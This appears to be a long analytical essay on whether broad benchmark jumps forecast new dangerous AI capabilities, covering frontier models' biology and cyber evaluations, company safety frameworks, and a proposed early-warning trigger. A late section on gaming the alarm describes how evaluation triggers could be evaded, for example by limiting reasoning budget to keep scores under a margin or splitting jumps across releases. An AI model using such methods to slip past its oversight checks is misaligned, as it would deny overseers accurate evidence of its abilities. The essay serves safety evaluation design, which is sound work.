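The first reasoning models are a better case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and the trend from there gives 1.94 for September. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16, about five months ahead of that trend, with its largest gains in mathematics, coding and science. OpenAI rated the related model o1-preview as a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons, one level below High. So the jump came without a new dangerous ability, although the rating was already a reason to watch biology.

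GPT-5 did better than its predecessors on most tests, but it did not jump above the trend. Projecting the trend forward from the 2.51 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025 gives 2.68 for August, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology, the same level it had given ChatGPT agent the month before.

### Safeguards without a jump

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic launched with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters to block help with weapons and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections and called the decision a precaution.

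No one could have predicted this decision from the general index. Ho and colleagues put Opus 4 at 2.26, barely above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and slightly below o1 at 2.28. The comparison with Sonnet is a little unfair to Opus 4, which had a smaller reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3, which had already been public for a month, scored 2.51. Its lead of 0.25 over Opus 4 equals more than five months of progress, so if general capability had determined which models needed safeguards, o3 should have had them first.

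Anthropic relied mainly on biology tests. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the second average by the first to get an uplift of 2.53. The uplift was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, and 1.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

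Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether such tests supported the decision. Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore only slightly inside the acceptable range. With groups this small, the control group could easily have scored 22% instead of 25%, which would have put the uplift at 2.86. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, so a borderline result was enough to require them.

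Results from other biology tests conflicted with the trial's. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a long virology task it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold for evidence of ASL-3 ability, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Yet the two models were almost level on a set of 42 hard software problems, where Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4. Someone who knew only the software scores would have expected both models to need the same protections.

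When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 protections, but warned that models in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then began to put the protections in place. The warning gave about three months' notice. It was based on the pace of progress and on results in biology, and there was no broad jump in between.

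Two months after Opus 4, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). A High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It describes the improvement as incremental and the previous models as already "on the cusp" of High.

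ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 on only some tests. It scored 91.4% on short factual questions, compared with 95.4% for o3 with web browsing, and performed about as well as o3 at cybersecurity. The biosecurity group SecureBio found an improvement mainly on tasks that required searching and combining many sources. On ten such questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent answered four correctly and o3 an average of 1.5. This selection favoured the agent, but the experts also found in open-ended testing that it could remove some practical obstacles for a malicious user.

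OpenAI explained that small gains can together push a model past a threshold even when each one looks minor. If the threshold is 100 and the last model scored 98, an ordinary gain of three points crosses it. An alarm triggered only by unusually large gains would miss this kind of danger.

### What leapt with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the only release in the table that combined a broad jump with a new dangerous ability. Anthropic reported large gains in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and research. It also found that the model could discover previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. The company therefore offered the model only to selected partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software, although its policy on catastrophic risks did not require this restriction.

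A successful attack requires finding a flaw and developing an exploit that uses it. Most of the measured improvement was in developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new benchmarks for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. The table also includes results from Anthropic's system card and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

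| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full code execution for 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | 21 |
| AISI network attack: average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network attack: complete successes in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The success rate rose by about 16 percentage points on both CyberGym and ExploitGym, but the odds of success rose 2.4-fold on CyberGym and about 12-fold on ExploitGym, where Opus 4.6 succeeded on less than 2% of tasks. A forecaster who had only the results from CyberGym, the older and easier test, would have badly underestimated the increase in odds on ExploitGym.

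AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack that runs from reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. AISI thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The average number of steps completed rose by only six, so part of the apparent leap comes from counting only complete attacks, an effect also raised in the debate over emergent abilities. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

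Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, which works much like its general index, to measure the size of the leap. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave little doubt that Mythos Preview was better at exploits than GPT-5.5.

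Early comparisons suggested that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that partners received in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so Epoch AI could see the gap clearly only after researchers published harder ones.

The evidence on finding software flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and even an older model would probably have found many more flaws with a large increase in spending. No unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code, so nobody has compared the models properly on a fixed budget.

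Reports from users are mixed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers at finding flaws, although the model found no entirely new class of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview may have improved mostly at judging which flaws matter and raising fewer false alarms, which would still save defenders a lot of work.

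### Where the skill came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If so, this fits the "deep" world, in which a dangerous ability appears without anyone aiming for it. But all three improvements are related to hacking, because an exploit is a program and a long attack requires a model to reason about obstacles and keep going alone. The case is therefore good evidence that skill carries over from neighbouring domains, but much weaker evidence that gains on science questions, for instance, would have predicted the hacking ability.

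OpenAI took a more direct route with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it trained specifically to identify software vulnerabilities. The model was the company's first release with a High rating in cybersecurity. A developer can evidently reach a dangerous level in this domain with or without such training, and general scores would be a poor guide to the results of training aimed at security.

*Claude Mythos #3*, a 2026 commentary, attributes the jump partly to the model's larger size. This is compatible with Anthropic's emphasis on human research, because making good use of a larger model also takes research. Under either explanation, the general scores and the cyber ability had a common cause and rose in the same training run.

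The sizes of the two jumps fit that explanation. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend on the general index and about seven months ahead on the Cyber-ECI, and the interval of 3 to 13 months includes both figures. Cyber ability may have risen no more than expected for a release that far ahead of the trend. The general index was therefore a reasonable coincident indicator for this release, but it gave no lead time.

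### Whether earlier releases gave notice

The general index gave no warning before Mythos Preview. Moving Anthropic's breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changed the slope before the break, so Opus 4.6 was close to the earlier trend line. Someone watching the index in February 2026 would have expected the next model to be an ordinary improvement.

Cyber tests of Opus 4.6 were more informative. In Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the model produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. It also got halfway through AISI's network attack on average. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls Opus 4.6 a notable jump in cyber ability. A forecaster could have taken the two Firefox successes as a sign that reliable exploits were close, or as luck.

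The warning looks stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onward got any further. A forecaster would want to see this kind of partial progress, but nobody had these results in February. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only after Mythos Preview was announced, and Cheng and colleagues explain that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview.

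Simple pass rates can also hide partial progress. Anthropic later turned the Firefox flaws into a formal test and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher when the test left out the two most exploitable flaws. Sonnet could probably identify these flaws as the best targets, which is part of the skill, but wasted its attempts on them because it could not finish the exploits.

In 2025 Anthropic and its partners began testing how much simulated money models could steal by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold funds on a blockchain. For models before Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 1.1 months. For the models since then, tested on an updated set of 12 exploits from 2026, it doubled every 0.7 months. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next best model. The measure is noisy because a few large contracts can dominate the total.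 Still, its rise through 2025 was a specific reason to worry about exploits before any jump in the general index.

This warning gave outsiders two months to prepare for the announcement of Mythos Preview, but it left hardly any time to get protections ready before the ability existed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and announced Mythos Preview on April 7. An early version of Mythos Preview was in internal use by February 24, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so it must already have been in training when Opus 4.6 gave the clearest public sign.

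The best evidence in this record that general ability gave warning of danger comes from inside Anthropic, where early signs of strong general ability prompted the 24-hour safety review. However, Anthropic has not published which scores it saw or when. Testing an early checkpoint can also mislead. A developer that tested the early version and assumed the rest of training would change little would have underestimated the finished April version. In AISI's first published results, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed each time.

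For other companies, Mythos Preview was a warning. Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI announced Astra, with its Critical rating, about five months after Mythos Preview. In biology, OpenAI's first High rating came two months after Anthropic's ASL-3 decision. A competitor's model that already has an ability shows that current methods can produce it. This is a much more specific reason for concern than a rise in unrelated scores, but it isn't available for the first model to develop the ability.

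### Breadth without danger, and danger without breadth

Gemini 3 Pro is a useful counterexample. Its launch table showed a lead on nineteen benchmarks, but in figures that Epoch AI collected, it scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, which requires models to carry out cyber operations from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's wide strength in ordinary tests clearly did not bring this ability. However, leading on many benchmarks is not the same as beating the trend, so Gemini 3 Pro may not have been a broad jump by the rule used here.

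Mythos Preview is a partial counterexample. Anthropic assessed it in the three main areas of danger and found a new level of ability only in cybersecurity, so a forecaster who knew only that a large jump was coming could not have known which danger to prepare for. In biology, experts found the model very good at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new approaches were feasible, and Anthropic concluded that it could not give major help with novel weapons. It nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences, but did worse than Opus 4.6 at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In AI research, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

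Dangerous capabilities can also appear in narrow systems, without broad improvement across benchmarks. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in less than six hours. The model had no broad abilities and would not have appeared on a general index. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but it is still a hazardous output, and tracking mathematics and coding scores would not have predicted it.

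The software around a model can also add abilities without improving the model. Only one system besides Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, for 2 of the 41 flaws and only with a proprietary scaffold (software that gives a model tools and manages its work). The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as discoveries by Mythos Preview.

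Once a company has applied a safety level to its strongest models, it can later apply that level to other models because an existing ability has spread. GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday chat model, was the first in OpenAI's Instant line that the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the two versions of GPT-5.6 that replaced it in August 2026 the same way. These abilities were not new, but more people gained access to them, which may matter a great deal for safety.

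### How much a few cases can show

Three of the eleven releases are too unclear to classify. Of the other eight, two were broad jumps and six were not. One of the two brought a new dangerous ability, as did three of the six, which is half of each group. By this rule, a broad jump made no difference to whether the same release brought a new dangerous ability.

Small changes to the rule reverse that result. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent were both precautions, so a stricter rule that counted only abilities testers had demonstrated would exclude them. Astra is also debatable, because it improved in several domains and an index other than Artificial Analysis's might have put it well above trend.

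| Rule | Broad jumps with a new ability | Other releases with a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Demonstrated abilities only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
| The same, with Astra as a broad jump | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

The last row classifies the cases in the way most favourable to watching broad jumps, but even this result is compatible with chance. If two new abilities fell at random among eight releases, both would land among the three jumps 3 times in 28, or 11% of the time. A researcher who tried several rules and reported only the best one would have an even weaker case.

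The choice of releases matters as much as the rule. Most releases in the table were included because somebody later considered them important for safety. Adding twenty ordinary releases, with neither a broad jump nor a new danger, would change the second row from 1 of 6 to 1 of 26. Broad jumps would then look far more informative, even though the data on the important releases would be the same. The cases also aren't independent, because a few companies built all these models with similar methods and learned from each other's results.

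These counts also cover only jumps and abilities that appeared in the same release, whereas a forecast requires the jump to come first. The first reasoning models are the only clear example of that order. Anthropic introduced its safeguards for Opus 4 eight months after they appeared, and OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology, to ChatGPT agent, two months later. Reasoning could well have contributed to both decisions, since both systems reason at length before answering.

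New dangerous capabilities have become so frequent that almost any event would seem to predict one. Under the stated rule, five appeared in the sixteen months from May 2025 to September 2026. From a random date in that period, the wait for the next one was about two and a half months on average. The waits after the jump to reasoning models (eight months) and after Mythos Preview (five months) were both longer.

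## Use as a warning trigger in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks are their published policies for handling dangerous abilities, and they set out which evidence leads to which precaution. Data from eleven releases are too limited to justify halting a training run when many benchmark scores rise at once. Adding two weeks of cyber tests requires much weaker evidence than halting a run does.

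### Anthropic's old trigger and its new one

Anthropic used to have a trigger based on general capability. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so a method that halves the training compute needed for the same performance doubles effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

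This trigger required a round of tests whenever a model was much stronger than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, whether or not it showed any sign of danger. Steady progress would set it off just as a sudden jump would, so it worked more like a testing schedule than an alarm. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. At twice that pace (81-fold a year), it takes less than four months.

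Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it separately analyses a newly released model if it considers the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This trigger is still based on general capability, but it depends on the company's judgement instead of a number like the old factor of four.

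The pace of progress matters for a different part of the policy, the threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". Acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the baseline rate, automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to bring even more acceleration. The baseline is the pace without significant help from AI, including the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations.

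Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar.

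Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, deeper alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems will search for threats. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that several of these plans come from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The company does promise to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

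The doubled pace is the closest thing in the policy to the signal examined here, but the policy refers to aggregate capabilities without setting a minimum number of domains. Progress concentrated in coding could therefore count if it moved the aggregate enough.

### The figure behind "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had to apply the new threshold almost immediately. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15. The public version reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

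The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

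The public wording was accurate, but the estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold of 2. If we assume, for illustration, that it had the same relative error as METR's later estimate for the AECI, whose 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but nobody could rule out a crossing from these numbers.

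METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

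Anthropic's public position then changed within 15 days. On October 26, in the prospectus for its share offering, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

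If the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, its determination came at least 118 days late. At twice the earlier pace, that is enough time for nearly eight months' worth of progress. The policy allows the company to act on acceleration it expects, which avoids waiting for benchmark trends to show it. But the company has not said publicly which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast when those models arrive.

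### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for these capabilities and sets indicator scores in advance. If a model reaches an indicator score, specialists investigate more deeply. This works much like an alarm that triggers further testing, but the automated tests cover the dangerous domains themselves rather than unrelated benchmarks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests.

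OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra after only a few days of internal results on agentic coding and cybersecurity, together with expert assessments. It told the public the next day. Nothing in its account suggests that gains in mathematics or science played a part.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has two indicators, which the company calls leading and lagging. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The agent would come before the faster progress it caused, but it would already be the dangerous capability, so a developer who waited for it would have no lead time.

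*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold pace is too permissive, and that it can't be measured because OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or "several months". It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months, or about 330 hours of work. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a model would reach that threshold in roughly 11 months, though a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon would shift the date by more than four months either way.

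That proposal uses a number that outsiders can check, which is an advantage. But it makes a halt depend on an uncertain measurement of very long tasks, and METR has few such tasks. The same threshold would be much easier to defend if it led to a month of intensive testing instead of a halt.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protections. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment. The February 2025 version of the framework attached alert thresholds to these evaluations to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Unlike a simple pass-or-fail threshold, these alerts allow for progress between tests, but again they apply to specific dangerous abilities.

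In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for certain domains to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but objects that decisions still depend on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act, leaves more room for a general trigger. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to define trigger points for additional tests throughout a model's life, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. The law firm Kennedys describes these tests as lighter-touch evaluations. Developers also have to estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions.

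A developer could therefore name a joint above-trend jump as a trigger point or use one to update its estimated dates, though the code requires neither. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match the code and a California law, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### Building a trigger

Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding precautions, before the one for automated research. A simultaneous jump across unrelated benchmarks could serve as one of these, provided that the developer writes down exactly what counts as a jump before seeing any scores.

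The developer first has to choose the benchmarks. It might be enough to cover mathematics, coding, science, computer use and long documents, with three unsaturated tests and a mix of answer formats in each. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge should stay out of the general score, because including them would make the forecast circular.

Next, the developer could set the expected score by fitting a trend to past models and freezing it. The trigger could then require a new model to be at least three months ahead of the trend on the combined index and above trend in at least four of the five domains. On Anthropic's trend of 13.6 points a year, three months is 3.4 points. Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above trend, would have met the index condition, and Opus 4.7, at 1.0 point above, would not. These results don't test whether three months is the right margin, because anyone choosing it now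 already knows them.

The false alarm rate depends on how widely models scatter around the trend. If ordinary models' residuals are normally distributed, 4.5% of these models will score at least 3.4 points above the trend when the standard deviation is 2 points, and 13% will when it is 3 points. The breadth condition removes some of these false alarms, but not many if residuals in different domains rise together.

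Freezing the trend line matters because refitting it to new models gradually hides an acceleration. Suppose progress speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year. After a year, a line refitted to that year's models will have a slope of 30, and the next fast-improving model will look normal. That model is 15 points above the original line, a full year of progress at the old pace. In September, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1's automated-research risk as low partly because its effect on internal progress was "in line with current trends". Matching the current trend is not very reassuring if that trend is nearly twice as steep as the old one.

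The developer has to apply the trigger to checkpoints to get any warning before the model is finished. A half-trained model scores below a finished one, so each checkpoint has to be compared with earlier models at the same stage of training. The developer could give each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning to make it usable on the tests, and keep checking through reinforcement learning, when many agentic skills develop.

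The tests also have to finish before training ends. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before release, so two weeks is a realistic length for a limited outside evaluation. If training takes 90 days and the developer checks every 10 days, the warning could come 10 days after a model crosses the margin, and a 14-day evaluation would bring the total delay to 24 days. With that delay, the model would have to cross the margin by day 66 for the results to arrive before training ends.

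Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 4.5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks would produce at least one 37% of the time. The real figure would be lower because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, but the developer might still require two alarms in a row and accept a 10-day delay.

The response to an alarm should depend on the strength of the evidence. A developer could run fuller dangerous-capability tests in biology, cyber and AI research, and restrict internal use of the checkpoint until the results arrive. It could also check that existing protections work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary, mentions that one of Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed. An alarm would not establish that the model is dangerous, and developers would still need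 to run the ordinary tests if there were no alarm.

### A scorecard with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a developer applies the trigger to 20 releases, and for 4 of them the next model has a new dangerous capability. The trigger fires for 3 of those 4 releases and for 4 of the other 16.

| | New dangerous ability follows | None follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 4 | 7 |
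| No alarm | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The hit rate is 3 / 4 = 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 4 / 16 = 25%. The precision, the share of alarms followed by a new dangerous ability, is 3 / 7 = 43%. An alarm raises the chance of a new dangerous ability from 20% to 43%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1 / 13 = 8%.

These results would be useful if they were reliable, but 20 releases are too few to show that they are. If the developer had picked 7 releases at random, there would have been a 10% chance of including at least 3 of the 4 important ones. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 19% to 99%. A real record this good would justify continuing to use the alarm, but would be a poor reason to rely on it.

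The alternative is to test every new model directly. Suppose a standard round of danger tests takes 10 person-weeks and detects 60% of new dangerous abilities, while an extended round takes 40 person-weeks and detects 90%. The developer uses the alarm for one release to decide how thoroughly to test the next model.

| Policy | Person-weeks for 20 models | Expected detections, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
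| Standard tests after an alarm only | 70 | 1.8 |
| Standard tests for every model | 200 | 2.4 |
| Standard tests for every model, extended tests after an alarm | 410 | 3.3 |
| Extended tests for every model | 800 | 3.6 |

Testing only after an alarm takes the least work of any policy but is the worst at finding dangerous models. It saves 130 person-weeks compared with running standard tests on every model, but leaves one of the four dangerous models untested. For a company that spends billions on training, that saving doesn't justify missing a dangerous model.

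The alarm works better for deciding which models get extended tests. Running extended tests after an alarm adds 0.9 expected detections to the 2.4 from standard tests and takes 210 extra person-weeks. Extending the tests for every model would add 1.2 and take 600 extra person-weeks. Extending them for seven models chosen at random would add only 0.42. If standard tests already detected 90% of dangerous capabilities, the alarm would add nothing in this example, because extended tests would find no more than standard ones.

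### Where direct tests fall short

A general signal is most useful when direct tests can no longer distinguish between models. In Anthropic's February assessment of automated research, most of the autonomy tests were already saturated, so the judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If 10% of all staff would have reported a worrying level of ability, a random sample of 16 would have had a 19% chance of including none of them.

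METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR recommended adding evidence that could serve better as a leading indicator. The commentary on the second risk report noted that by August even Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. A frozen general trend would at least have shown whether the next model was unusually strong, and so whether another small survey was enough.

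An alarm could also prompt earlier preparation for slow tests. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices can take months, while a developer can run ordinary benchmarks on a checkpoint in about a day. If those benchmarks raised an alarm, the trial's organisers could recruit participants before the model was finished. A false alarm would waste some preparation, but the organisers would probably need the participants for a later model anyway.

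The signal is less useful when no direct test exists. A broad jump in scores might persuade a developer to write one, but it would not show which ability to test. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to develop better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to study how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability. This work is probably a better use of researchers' time than refining a general warning signal, because it could link particular scores to particular dangers.

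Cybersecurity benefits least from a general alarm for now. Developers can run exploit tests automatically, new tests such as ExploitBench show large differences between models, and partial progress on these tests is more informative than a rise in science scores. The alarm would mostly duplicate their results until strong models saturate these tests too.

### Gaming the alarm

Developers currently control most of the evidence. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. That is enough scores for a broad index, but a developer that chooses which ones to include can make an improvement look broader or narrower than it is. An outside evaluator could instead select the tests before training, draw a random subset for each checkpoint and run some of them itself.

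Attaching consequences to the scores would make this problem worse. At present, companies want high scores because high scores help sell models. If a large jump meant a month of delay, a developer might keep a model's score just under the margin, perhaps by giving the model less time to reason during the test. The rule therefore has to specify the reasoning budget and tools as well as the benchmarks, and evaluators need to repeat some tests with more generous settings.

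A developer could also avoid an alarm by splitting one jump into several releases. If the alarm requires a gain of 3.4 points over the previous release, a 6-point jump split into two 3-point releases would not trigger it. Comparing each model with the last one that underwent the fuller tests would catch the second release. Anthropic's old fourfold rule worked this way, because it counted compute growth since the last full assessment. The company's current rule for extra analyses compares new models with those whose risks it has analysed in public, and a system card can count as such an analysis, so a series of short system cards could keep resetting the reference point.

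Training a model on tasks that resemble the tests can also cause a false alarm, because scores rise without a general improvement. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by keeping some questions secret and writing fresh versions of public ones. If a model gains 15 points on the public version and only 3 on the fresh one, most of the larger gain probably comes from the targeted training. But the developer should still run tests for dangerous capabilities if the trained skill is closely related to hacking, since targeted training can create a real ability.

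Hard secret tests are expensive to produce, and a new test has no past scores to show a trend. Developers can partly solve the second problem by keeping old models and running them on each new test. Scores from six past models would give a rough trend on the first day, if the test includes some tasks those models can do.

Redaction makes the alarm hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up. A developer could publish a frozen rule and whether its latest model triggered it, which would reveal much less than training metrics would. An outside reviewer could then verify the calculation from the private scores.

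Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, but the public might never have learned of a less favourable review. For the later review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything. Anthropic's policy now requires at least one full external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. An early warning would come before that threshold, so it would need its own review requirement. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain METR's full report.

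A more basic weakness is that a narrow improvement can be dangerous without moving the general index much. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the capability index, about six weeks of progress at 13.6 points a year, but its score jumped on a test of whether models could substitute for researchers. A general alarm with a three-month margin would not have gone off.

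The developer could add an alarm for an unusually large gain in any single domain, such as coding. If the broad alarm goes off for 25% of harmless releases and the narrow one independently goes off for 10%, at least one will go off for 1 − 0.75 × 0.90, or about 33%, of harmless releases. That rate may be acceptable when the response is more testing. Neither alarm would catch a specialised system such as the drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules, so the developer of such a system would have to test it directly for hazardous outputs.
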